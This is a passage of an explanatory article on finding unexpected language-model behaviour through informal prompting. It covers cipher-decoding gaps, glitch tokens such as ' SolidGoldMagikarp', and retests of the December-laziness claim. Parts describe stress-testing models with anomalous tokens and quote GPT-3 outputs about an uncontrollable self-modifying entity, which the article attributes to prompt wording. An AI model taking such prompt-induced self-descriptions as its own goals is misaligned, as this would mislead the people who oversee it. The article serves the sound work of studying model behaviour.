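# Using prompt sandboxes to find unexpected behaviour in language models

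## What a prompt sandbox is and what informal search can show

A prompt sandbox is any interface in which a person types text freely to a language model, sees the result immediately, and revises the text in response. A chat window is one, and so is a research website that displays numbers from inside the model next to its answer. (Engineers also use "sandbox" in a different sense, to mean the sealed computing environment in which AI agents run.) Researchers and ordinary users have noticed a lot of strange behaviour this way, much of which nobody had planned to measure. Some of it held up when people tested it properly and some did not, and it is difficult to tell which is which.

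In one short session, a user gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a sentence in a shift cipher and asks for the plain English. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns *How* into *Ipx*. This sentence has a shift of 13, and GPT-4 correctly decodes it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." The user then encodes the same sentence with a shift of 12 and changes the instruction to match. GPT-4 returns "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English but unrelated to the message. Members of online forums have long used a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, while hardly anyone uses a shift of 12. Perhaps GPT-4 has learned the popular cipher without learning the general method of counting back along the alphabet.

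Both answers are real and come from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which also estimates that rot-13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than the 12-place shift. But the session is a reconstruction. McCoy and colleagues predicted the gap from theory and then measured it, whereas a person using a sandbox would find the gap by chance and look for a theory afterwards.

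### Some vocabulary

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. GPT-4's use of tokens instead of letters does not seem to explain its trouble with ciphers, since it correctly spelled 99.9 percent of the 1,000 one-token words that McCoy and colleagues asked it to spell. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The sampling temperature controls how it picks. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it is more likely to pick less probable ones.

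A language model contains a very large number of small computing units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it produces while the model processes a given input. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A reward is a score that a training procedure gives to the model's outputs, often based on human ratings. The procedure then adjusts the model to increase that score.

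### Three kinds of interface

The simplest sandboxes show only text. A playground, which is a web page that model providers offer to developers, usually exposes settings such as the temperature. A chat window usually hides these settings, and the provider may add instructions to whatever the user types, so someone who sees an odd answer there may not know exactly what system produced it. McCoy and colleagues noticed, without studying it systematically, that GPT-4 was much better at reversing a sequence of words in the chat window than through the programming interface they used for their experiments.

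Text-only interfaces now often show a model's intermediate text as well as its answer, which is a change since 2023. In an April 2026 test on the programming blog Invent with Python (2026), several chat models received a rot-13 message with a request to use the name Christopher if they understood it. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 replied "Yes, Christopher" after seven seconds. A DeepSeek model took 21 seconds and displayed its working, in which it identified rot-13 as a likely candidate. But the test used only one message, in the most popular shift, so it doesn't show how models handle the shift of 12.

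Other sandboxes also show the model's internals. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, offers several ways to view them. Its lenses, such as the Jacobian lens of 2026, turn internal activity into readable words. On its steering page, a visitor can strengthen or weaken a chosen internal direction while the model writes, and can set the temperature, steering strength and random seed. A search page runs the visitor's text through a model and lists which of more than 50 million stored directions respond to it most. Neuronpedia also has circuit graphs, which came out of the release announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). A visitor types a prompt and gets a diagram of the internal features that contributed to the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can associate with some concept. Anthropic describes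 the diagram as a partial account of the steps the model took. With the accompanying code, a researcher can then run a small experiment by changing a feature's value and observing whether the output changes, which tests the feature's role better than inspecting the diagram alone.

The extra view is available only for models whose makers have released the weights. Those on Neuronpedia's list range from the old GPT-2 Small to Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Outsiders who want to study a closed commercial model can work only with text.

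The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) is a similar but simpler tool. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* describes a prompt editor and a salience display, which marks the parts of the prompt that most influenced the output. Google advises developers to probe their models and "investigate surprises", and to involve colleagues from policy and legal teams, because people with different expertise will find different things undesirable.

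In a side-by-side interface, a person sends one prompt to two models, or two versions of a prompt to one model, as in the cipher session, and sees the two answers next to each other. If only one thing differs between the two sides, the comparison narrows down the cause of a difference in the answers. But at any temperature above zero, the same prompt can give two different answers, so a contrast between two single replies may be due to chance. The remedy is to send each prompt many times and compare how often each kind of answer appears.

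### Exploring and confirming

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) is the most explicit defence of this sort of work. Holtzman and Tan distinguish exploratory prompting, in which a researcher tries new prompts on a model to discover new behaviour, from prompting studies, which are formal experiments that vary prompts in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis. They separate both from prompt engineering, the search for the wording that scores best on a task, because a prompt engineer need not make any claim about why the wording works.

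Holtzman and Tan also argue that prompting has revealed abilities that nobody knew to look for, whereas interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that researchers already held. One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers found that models did better on mathematics problems when the prompt elicited written-out reasoning, and later that adding "let's think step by step" was enough. Developers have since built training procedures around that discovery. Holtzman and Tan also give reasons why prompting should be good at finding unexpected abilities. Training has shaped how models respond to language. Prompting is inexpensive and works on models of any size. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same model with only one detail changed, which psychologists cannot do with people.

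This history shows that prompting can lead to discoveries, but it includes only the successes, so it gives little indication of how often a hunch from prompting turns out to be right. Holtzman and Tan acknowledge that claims of novel behaviour often don't hold up because the behaviour fails to generalise.

The other half of the claim depends on what counts as a discovery. Consider induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence. If "Neel Nanda" has already appeared in a text, they make "Nanda" a likely continuation the next time "Neel" appears. Holtzman and Tan cite them as a case in which interpretability followed behaviour, since researchers had already observed that language models copy. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the finding, describes it differently in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He says his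 team found induction heads by taking apart a two-layer toy model, and later found them in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Both accounts can be true, since prompting had revealed the copying and looking inside the models revealed the mechanism. Holtzman and Tan have a strong case if only new behaviour counts as discovery, but a much weaker one if a new mechanism counts too. They do see the two methods as complementary, using prompting to find anomalies and interpretability to formalise them and suggest where to look next. Their stronger claim is best treated as open, and cases from 2023 to 2026 can test it because some began with a typed prompt and others with a display of the model's internals.

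Nanda (2025) draws a similar line between exploring and confirming, but within interpretability research. *How I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. In exploration, the researcher aims to gain information by plotting things, trying things and following curiosity, with no clear hypothesis and often without knowing which questions to ask. Nanda thinks junior researchers get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and feel bad that they don't. In understanding, the researcher looks for evidence for and against specific hypotheses. In distillation, the researcher turns the result into claims that would persuade a sceptical outsider, which is harder than persuading oneself.

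A researcher moves from exploration to understanding when they can write the hypothesis down and have some idea of what evidence would show it to be true or false. Nanda's example is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special token that closes the user's turn, whereas "something interesting must change when a model becomes a chatbot" does not qualify. The hunch about ciphers nearly meets this standard, but it still needs a list of shifts, a measure of how common each one is, and a statement of what scores would show it to be false.

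In the 2023 interview, Nanda described three modes of work: confirming a guess, trying to break it, and exploring a confusing system without a set direction to gain what he calls surface area. He said the third had been the most productive for him. He also cautioned that people who have no idea what is going on find it hard to notice what is surprising, which applies to anyone exploring a model through a chat window. He recommends having at least two hypotheses in mind and expecting both to be wrong.

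### What a planned evaluation can miss

A person typing at random can find something new about a model even after laboratories have run thousands of test questions on it. There are at least three reasons for this, and the cipher results illustrate all of them.

An evaluation measures only what its designers thought to measure. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the later journal version of their study, that most evaluations start from a property people want a model to have. A tester who wants to know whether a model can decode rot-13 will collect rot-13 messages and count the correct answers. The tester would not think to sort the messages by how likely the hidden sentence is in English, because people who teach ciphers don't mention it. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the hidden sentence was ordinary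 English and only 13 percent when it was a jumble of unlikely words.

An evaluation also reports averages, which hide rare events. Suppose a model gives a bizarre reply to one prompt in a thousand. A test of 100 prompts then has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such reply, and if one does occur, it changes the score by only one point. Averages also hide patterns. GPT-4 scored 82 percent on messages with a shift of 1, 76 percent on a shift of 3 and about 50 percent on a shift of 13 (rot-13), but under 3 percent on each of the other 22 shifts. The mean over all 25 shifts is roughly 10 percent, which could equally describe a model that is weak at every shift or one that manages three and fails at the rest.

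Finally, an evaluation uses a fixed set of prompts, and its writer has usually chosen the familiar version of each task. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it was right 33 percent of the time. When they changed the rule to 7/5 and 31, it was never right. GPT-4 scored 76 percent when asked to join the first letters of a list of words, but 3 percent when asked to join the second letters. A person in a sandbox can make this kind of change on a whim, without waiting for someone to revise a benchmark.

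This supports informal search only to a limited extent, because McCoy and colleagues found these gaps with planned experiments. They noted that training consists mostly of predicting the next word of Internet text, asked what habits this should produce, and wrote tests for them. With a good theory, an evaluator can find problems that nobody would otherwise look for. Informal search is useful where no such theory exists yet.

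### Why a hunch needs fresh data

The two answers about planning and the apocalypse led the person to the hunch that GPT-4 decodes popular ciphers and fails on rare ones. Because the person made up the hunch to fit those answers, the answers could not have counted against it, so they neither test nor support it.

The two answers also fit other explanations, so they cannot show which one is right. Thirteen is half of 26, so shifting a letter 13 places forward or back gives the same result, and perhaps GPT-4 manages rot-13 because of that symmetry. Perhaps it can do odd shifts but not even ones. Or perhaps it can do a shift of 12 and only made a mistake on this sentence.

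New messages can help separate these explanations. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts, with 100 ordinary sentences for each. If symmetry were the explanation, shifts of 1 and 3 should have failed, but they did better than 13. If odd shifts were special, 5, 7, 9 and 11 should have worked, but all of them scored below 3 percent. A shift of 12 also scored below 3 percent, so a single unlucky sentence doesn't explain its failure. If popularity were the explanation, the successes should fall on the most common shifts, and they did. The three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text, are 1, 3 and 13. However, rot-13 is by far the most common of the three and has the lowest score. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4 in its mix of forum posts and explanatory articles, but they leave the question open.

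The longer a session runs, the more likely it is to produce a strange answer by chance. Someone who tries fifty prompts and remembers only the one about the apocalypse has kept the strangest of fifty answers. Researchers can guard against this selection effect with preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting the data. The first observation is still useful because it helps the researcher decide where to look, which is often the hardest part.

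### Sparks and Embers

Early research on GPT-4 included both exploratory prompting and careful testing, done by different people. In March 2023, Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described what they had found by trying things on an early version of the model. Holtzman and Tan class it as exploratory prompting. The abilities it reported included writing stories with a message hidden in the initial letters and programming a small 3D game from scratch. *Embers of Autoregression* followed in September. Holtzman and Tan present it as the careful prompting study that showed some of these impressive abilities were less general than hoped. They highlight its finding that GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same cipher.

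GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences correctly from rot-13 but encoded 21 percent correctly. This is peculiar because encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation on letters, so anyone who can do one by counting can also do the other.

McCoy and colleagues have an explanation for the wider pattern, and it takes one line of probability. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is, by Bayes' rule, looking for the output that maximises

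P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, the first factor should determine the answer, since only one plaintext could have produced a given coded message. The second factor, the probability of the output as text, should be irrelevant. But if the model's estimate of the first factor is noisy, several candidates remain possible, and the second factor then biases the model towards likely text. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4 carries out this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as if it did. When they encoded the sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded *chanted* as *changed*. When they gave it a message encoded with a shift of 10, which is rarely used, it produced a passage from *Hamlet*.

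The same reasoning may explain why scores are higher for decoding than for encoding. A pull towards likely text helps with decoding, which produces English, but not with encoding, which produces apparent gibberish. If so, the gap should shrink when the English itself is unlikely, and it does. For jumbled sentences, the scores were 13 percent for decoding and 11 percent for encoding, a difference well within chance with 100 sentences in each condition.

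This does not refute *Sparks*. McCoy and colleagues' eleven tasks do not include the hidden-message story or the 3D game, and they note that *Sparks* has its own section on the limits of next-word prediction. They claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that a model cannot do them. When they let GPT-4 reason step by step, its cipher scores rose substantially, but the same pattern remained.

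Later work confirmed the pattern but also showed that this correction to the enthusiasm of early 2023 had gone somewhat too far. For the 2024 version, McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Every model except Gemini 1.0, which scored near zero on all ciphers, had a spike in accuracy at a shift of 13, but Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method of decoding. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examined more models with step-by-step reasoning and accounted for the number of steps each shift requires. It took a middle position, accepting that the weaknesses are real but not that they fully describe what the models can do.

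The following cases differ in the model, the interface and how the odd behaviour was found, but the same five questions apply to each. What did people see? What did any measurements from the time show? Which explanation did people give first? How did someone then test that explanation on prompts that hadn't suggested it? What still held after the test?

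## Glitch tokens: the strings GPT-3 could not repeat

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked ChatGPT about the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", and ChatGPT treated it as the word "distribute". They then asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat similar strings, and got back evasions, insults and nonsense. People now call such strings glitch tokens. Rumbelow (who also appears as Jessica Cooper) and Watkins were working at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They announced the finding the next month in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023).

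### How the strings turned up

Rumbelow and Watkins had been working on something else, a method for finding the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a given output. Researchers already do this with image classifiers by adjusting the pixels of a random picture, step by step, until the score for "goldfish" is as high as possible. Text is harder because words can't be changed in small steps. But a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2), and these numbers can be changed gradually. Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted the embeddings while keeping them close to those of real tokens.

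The method relies on related tokens having similar embeddings. To see whether they do, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into clusters, and many of the clusters made sense. They then looked up the real token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting it to sum up the cluster's theme. Instead they kept finding the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". (The space at the front is part of the token.)

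They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings. They then guessed that the tokens lay unusually close to the centroid, the average position of the whole vocabulary. This was right for the smallest GPT-2 and for GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, reports that in GPT-J " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 units from the centroid, while the average token is 1.00 away. In GPT-2 XL, however, the strange tokens are among the farthest from the centroid.

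They found little explanation in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT. It had no temperature setting and changed from day to day, so they soon moved to OpenAI's playground and a GPT-3 model called davinci-instruct-beta, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature to zero and asked the model to repeat each string, using twelve prompts that differed only slightly in wording and punctuation. One reply to "StreamerBot" was "You're a jerk." Other strings produced "I can't hear you" or unrelated words spelled out letter by letter. For " guiActiveUn", the model produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

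The last pair is also odd because the same prompt should always give the same answer at temperature zero. With many of these tokens, the answer reliably varied. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the cause was rounding error, which can differ slightly between runs. These differences rarely matter when one token is far more probable than the rest, but they can change which token the model picks when several are almost tied. Such near-ties might occur if the model has learned nothing useful about the input.

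Finding the glitch tokens took both clustering and prompting. Clustering picked a handful of strings out of 50,257, most of which nobody would have thought to type, but it didn't show how GPT-3 would respond to them. Someone else exploring GPT-2's embeddings had already noticed many strange tokens and guessed that they came from machine-readable files and were of little use to the model. The guess was good, but nobody discovered the failure until Rumbelow and Watkins put the strings into prompts. Holtzman and Tan expect prompting to find anomalies and interpretability to explain them, but in this case an anomaly inside the model led to the prompts.

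### Why some tokens are almost untrained

Developers build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A long string gets its own token if it occurs often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer.

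The glitch tokens " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are usernames from the Reddit forum r/counting, where people count upwards by posting one number after another. A prolific poster's username can appear there more than a hundred thousand times. Other glitch tokens come from the code of shopping websites and the log files of games such as *Minecraft*.

OpenAI then trained the models on more carefully selected text, which probably contained few of these pages. A model that keeps separate embeddings for reading and writing improves a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, so the embedding of an unseen token stays close to its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. On the output side, each training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next token. An unseen token is never correct, so the model learns never to produce it. Repeating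 the string requires the model to both read and produce the token, so both problems interfere.

*explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* offers a geometric account of the output side. To choose the next token, a model gives each token a score by multiplying its embedding *e* with a list of numbers *h* that represents the text so far. Suppose that *e* lies inside the cloud formed by the other embeddings, so that it is a weighted average of them, with weights *w* that are positive and add up to 1. Then

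e · h = Σ wⱼ (eⱼ · h) ≤ the largest of the eⱼ · h.

Whatever the text, some other token scores at least as high as this token, so the model would not choose it at temperature zero, except perhaps in a tie. This would explain the tokens near the centroid in GPT-2 small. It may also help explain why GPT-2 XL, where the strange tokens are far from the centroid, was better at repeating them. But three models are not enough to establish this, and a model can also write a string by assembling it from smaller tokens. Watkins, commenting as mwatkins, reported that he tricked ChatGPT into saying a few of the strings, so "unspeakable", an early name for them, was too strong.

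Rumbelow and Watkins found that three open models copied nonsense strings much more reliably than glitch tokens, so looking like gibberish does not explain why glitch tokens are hard to copy. They showed each model a few examples of copying, followed by a new string. GPT-J copied all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. GPT-2 small copied 82 words, 89 nonsense strings and 18 glitch tokens, and GPT-2 XL copied 98, 94 and 43. A tokenizer usually splits a random string into short pieces that appear often in the model's training data, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token that hardly appears there at all.

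### A search through the whole vocabulary

The first glitch tokens the researchers found happened to lie near cluster centres. To find the rest, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each token in the vocabulary. A program discarded the tokens that the model repeated correctly, leaving a few thousand. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to copy these in lists of fifty, which left 374.

Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 of the 374 tokens as "merely confused". These are mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and "ysics", which it repeated as "physics". These fragments are common in the training data, but almost always as part of a longer word, so the model completes the word. They classed the other 133 as "truly weird", because these made ChatGPT stall or invent something, or made davinci-instruct-beta produce something bizarre.

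They drew this line by eye and called their definition fuzzy. Their list of 241 includes "aterasu" and " Leilan", both of which they later added to the list of glitch tokens. Watkins later ran many more prompts over the whole vocabulary and scored each token by how often GPT-3 or GPT-J reproduced it. A low score could still mean either phenomenon, since a model can fail to repeat "acebook" without any of the strange behaviour seen with " SolidGoldMagikarp".

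### Fishing for Magikarp

If the explanation is right, other models should have glitch tokens too, and researchers should be able to find them from the embeddings before prompting the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) tested this on 24 open models.

They first set aside tokens that their test could not handle, such as partial characters and tokens that no input text can produce. They then ranked the rest by a number computed from the embeddings. For models with separate input and output embeddings, this was the length of the input embedding, which should be close to zero if the token hardly ever appeared in training. Some models use one table for both jobs, and there Land and Bartolo took a group of tokens known to be unused, averaged their embeddings to get a reference *u*, and calculated how far each token's embedding *e* points away from it:

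distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|).

A small distance is suspicious because training pushes all unseen tokens in much the same direction.

Finally, Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens with three repetitive prompts. One describes a device that copies its input exactly, shows it copying the token many times, and stops where the token should come next. If the token is ordinary, the model gives it a high probability of coming next. They confirmed a candidate only if its probability stayed below 1 percent on all three prompts.

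Every model tested had confirmed tokens. These typically made up 5 to 50 percent of the candidates, or 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary, but some models fell well outside these ranges.

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built on the model's own training data | 10 / 993 |
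| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's later tokenizer, extended | 556 / 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's later tokenizer, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 |

The most informative comparison is between GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which use the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's developers built the tokenizer from the text they trained the model on. OLMo was trained on different text and has many times more confirmed tokens, as the explanation predicts. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

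OLMo also allows a more direct check because its training data are public. Land and Bartolo counted how often each token occurred in them and found that their embedding measures followed the counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones. They also ran the prompting test on nearly the whole OLMo vocabulary, 49,575 tokens, and 191 met the 1 percent standard. More than nine in ten of those were in the 2 percent already flagged as suspicious.

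In one case, researchers could trace strings to their source because the developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, published the data behind its tokenizer. A string can enter the vocabulary because one document repeats it. A single document about the maximum length of Java variable names had produced several long tokens made of run-together *lorem ipsum*, and one file of Wordle solutions had produced tokens for Swiss German dialects.

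The embeddings of closed models are not public, so Land and Bartolo went back to prompting. They asked each model to reformat a list of passwords without changing any of them, and hid suspect tokens among the passwords. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer and new problem tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 failed on some of the suspect tokens, while the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer, failed on none. The programmer Simon Willison had reported a related case in 2023, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string probably comes from the Reddit user davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times on r/counting.

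*Fishing for Magikarp* is strong evidence for the mechanism, because most of the models it tested were not involved in the original discovery and its test had a fixed threshold. However, Land and Bartolo note that some tokens pass the test and still cause errors in ordinary use, and they studied only tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding. Their threshold also measures only whether a model can produce a token, so it cannot explain why one model answered with an insult and another with "distribute".

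### The " petertodd" readings

The wrong answers are partly systematic. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes using them to identify which base models OpenAI had made its instruction-following models from, since the odd replies of the two correlated. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", text-davinci-002 reliably said "disperse", while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT said "distribute". It is therefore reasonable to ask why a token leads to one answer and not another.

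Watkins pursued that question furthest with " petertodd", which seems to be the username of a Bitcoin developer. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023), he stresses that none of the output is meant to describe a real person. His interest began when he added the word "immediately" to a request on a whim, and davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. The same change had no notable effect with the other glitch tokens. Watkins concluded that machine learning theory could explain why the token caused erratic output, but not why the output took this form. He then requested poems, folktales, word associations and interviews, and saw recurring themes of tyranny, entropy, gods and world domination.

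He reports that he asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times. Of the resulting poems, 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", another glitch token and the name of a character in the mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*, while only twelve mentioned " petertodd". These counts show, without any interpretation of the poems, that the model tended to replace one glitch token with another when given that prompt.

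Watkins's reading of " petertodd" as a villain has weaker support. He asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from a given story or tradition was most closely related to the string, with 250 completions for each. Satan came first for the Bible with 75, Sauron for *The Lord of the Rings* with 78, and the Master for *Doctor Who* with 151. But the model might often name Sauron for any unfamiliar word. Watkins says his data files include controls with random tokens "where appropriate", but he gives no baseline alongside these figures. The pattern also varied with the model. The top answers from text-davinci-003 included the priest Melchizedek, C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Data from *Star Trek*, none of whom is a villain.

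Some of the darkest passages came from prompts that already contained the same theme. In one case the base model, davinci, described " petertodd" as a self-modifying loop that could not be made to do anything it didn't want. Watkins put these lines into the next prompt, and the model continued with what he calls "a kind of psychotic malevolence". A language model continues the text it is given, so this output is weak evidence of the token's own effect.

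He tested the claim that text-davinci-003 associated " petertodd" with artificial intelligence by running the same prompts with "petertogg", an invented name that looks similar, and with " gmaxwell", a glitch token from the username of another Bitcoin developer. The table gives the approximate share of completions that mentioned AI.

| Prompt | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
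| Say something reassuring about it | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Cross it with language | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| Let it steer human civilisation | 60% | 4% | 4% |

If each figure rests on Watkins's usual 250 completions, the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The invented name makes it unlikely that just any odd name would have the same effect, and " gmaxwell" makes it unlikely that just any Bitcoin-related glitch token would. So the association was probably real in that model. But Watkins had only two comparison strings, and he had already seen the theme in other completions, including haiku about the robot villain Ultron. These controls cannot establish his further suggestion that the model linked the token with AI systems "such as itself".

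A reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp II* gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language in which something expressed its internal state and objectives, and asked for a sentence in that language. The model wrote about a powerful being that could distribute its code across the universe. Watkins suggested trying random strings or ordinary tokens instead. As a control, the reader left out the list, and the model described a "sentient being" striving to reach its highest potential. The grand self-description therefore came at least partly from the wording of the request.

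### When the model is gone

On 14 February 2023, about a week after the announcement, ChatGPT began to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" without difficulty. Watkins assumed that OpenAI had patched it to avoid embarrassment. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, published in January 2024, he says he has come to doubt this, and considers whether OpenAI might have trained davinci-instruct-beta further during 2023. Users of a hosted model cannot easily settle such questions, because a company can change the system behind a name without telling anyone.

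That article is subtitled *The final days of open GPT-3 research*, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-3 models that Watkins used. Anyone can still read his saved completions and count the words in them, but nobody can run a control that he left out, such as asking davinci-instruct-beta 250 times which character from *The Lord of the Rings* is most like "petertogg".

Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15 percent of the completions in their tests of davinci-instruct-beta included " newcom", an ordinary token that the model could repeat. They suspected that it had a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they could not check because OpenAI had not published them. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show the same tendency, and GPT-J does not seem to share GPT-3's associations with " petertodd" either, so the open models cannot replace the missing ones for studying either behaviour. Their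 weights are public, however, so anyone can still ask GPT-J to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

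## December answers and promised tips: what retesting showed

A single reply was enough to show that GPT-3 could not repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Most patterns people notice while chatting are fainter, such as answers that seem a little shorter than last month's, or a little better when the request ends a certain way. One reply cannot show a difference this small. Two such claims spread in late 2023. One was that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had just released, wrote less in December. The other was that language models gave better answers to people who promised a tip.

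### The winter break hypothesis

Science Times (2023) reports that on the day after Thanksgiving, ChatGPT left a task unfinished and told a user to fill in the remaining data. Other users described similar "lazy" answers. On 8 December, OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any change. A user named Mike Swoopskee then suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

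Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, tested this through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets developers write the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. He wrote one system prompt that gave the month as May and another that gave it as December. He then sent the same request many times with each, asking for a machine learning program written without libraries.

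Lynch's post, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, reports 477 answers for each month. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 212, or about 5 percent. The post gives no unit, but Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes the figures as characters. Lynch reported a t-test, which compares two averages, with a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the month had no effect.

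Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, repeated the comparison in ChainForge, his tool for testing prompts, with about 80 answers per month, and found no significant difference. On 12 December he posted that he still couldn't reproduce the result "at N=240", and concluded that ChatGPT had no seasonal affective disorder.

### What the failed retests could show

A retest that is too small can miss a real effect. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and Lynch's figures are enough to estimate the retest's power.

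The calculation needs the effect size *d*, which is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. With *n* answers in each group, the t-test's statistic is roughly

t ≈ d × √(n / 2).

A p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a *t* of about 5.2. With 477 answers per month, that means average answer length differed between the months by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* ≈ 0.34), where the standard deviation of individual answers was about 630 characters. With only 80 answers per month, an effect of this size gives an expected *t* of about 2.1. The usual threshold for significance is just under 2, so a retest of that size would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

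Arawjo's post doesn't make clear whether 240 was the number per month or the total, which would mean 120 per month. This makes a large difference:

| Answers per month | Chance of detecting Lynch's effect | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 44% |
| 120 | 73% | 27% |
| 240 | 96% | 4% |

At the usual threshold, a test with 80 answers per month would find no significant difference 95 percent of the time if the month has no effect, and 44 percent of the time if Lynch's effect is real. The first failure was therefore only about twice as likely without the effect as with it, which is weak evidence against it. With 240 answers per month, a failure would be about twenty times as likely without the effect, which would seriously weaken Lynch's claim. These comparisons assume that Arawjo used the same request, model version and settings as Lynch.

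Reporting the size of the difference with its margin of error would have been more useful. With 80 answers per month, the margin is about 200 characters in either direction. Even if Arawjo had found the same average length for both months, his data would have been compatible with a December shortfall almost as large as the one Lynch reported.

Arawjo also argued that a t-test could not be used because he found that the answer lengths did not follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. This was sensible to check, but it does not by itself rule out a t-test, which needs only the averages to be roughly normal. Averages of 477 answers usually are, even when the individual answers are not. A lopsided distribution is also unlikely to turn a chance difference into a p-value of two in ten million.

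The order of the requests could matter more. If Lynch collected all the May answers and then all the December ones, any change on OpenAI's side in between would look like an effect of the month. He doesn't say in his post whether he alternated the two months.

### One request and two dates

Even if Lynch's result was correct, it would concern only one request. Sending that request 477 times shows very precisely how the month affects its answers, but gives almost no evidence about other requests. *Can We Count on LLMs?* discusses the mistake of generalising from one request to others, which it calls the fixed-effect fallacy. In its tests of GPT-4 on simple tasks, such as counting the items in a list, trivial changes to the wording produced differences far too large to be chance, so a result for one wording may not hold for another.

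A short formula shows why more repetitions don't help. Suppose the effect of the month varies between requests with a standard deviation of τ. A researcher tests *k* requests and collects *n* answers per month for each. If σ is the spread of answers to a single request, the squared standard error of the average effect is

τ² / k + 2σ² / (kn).

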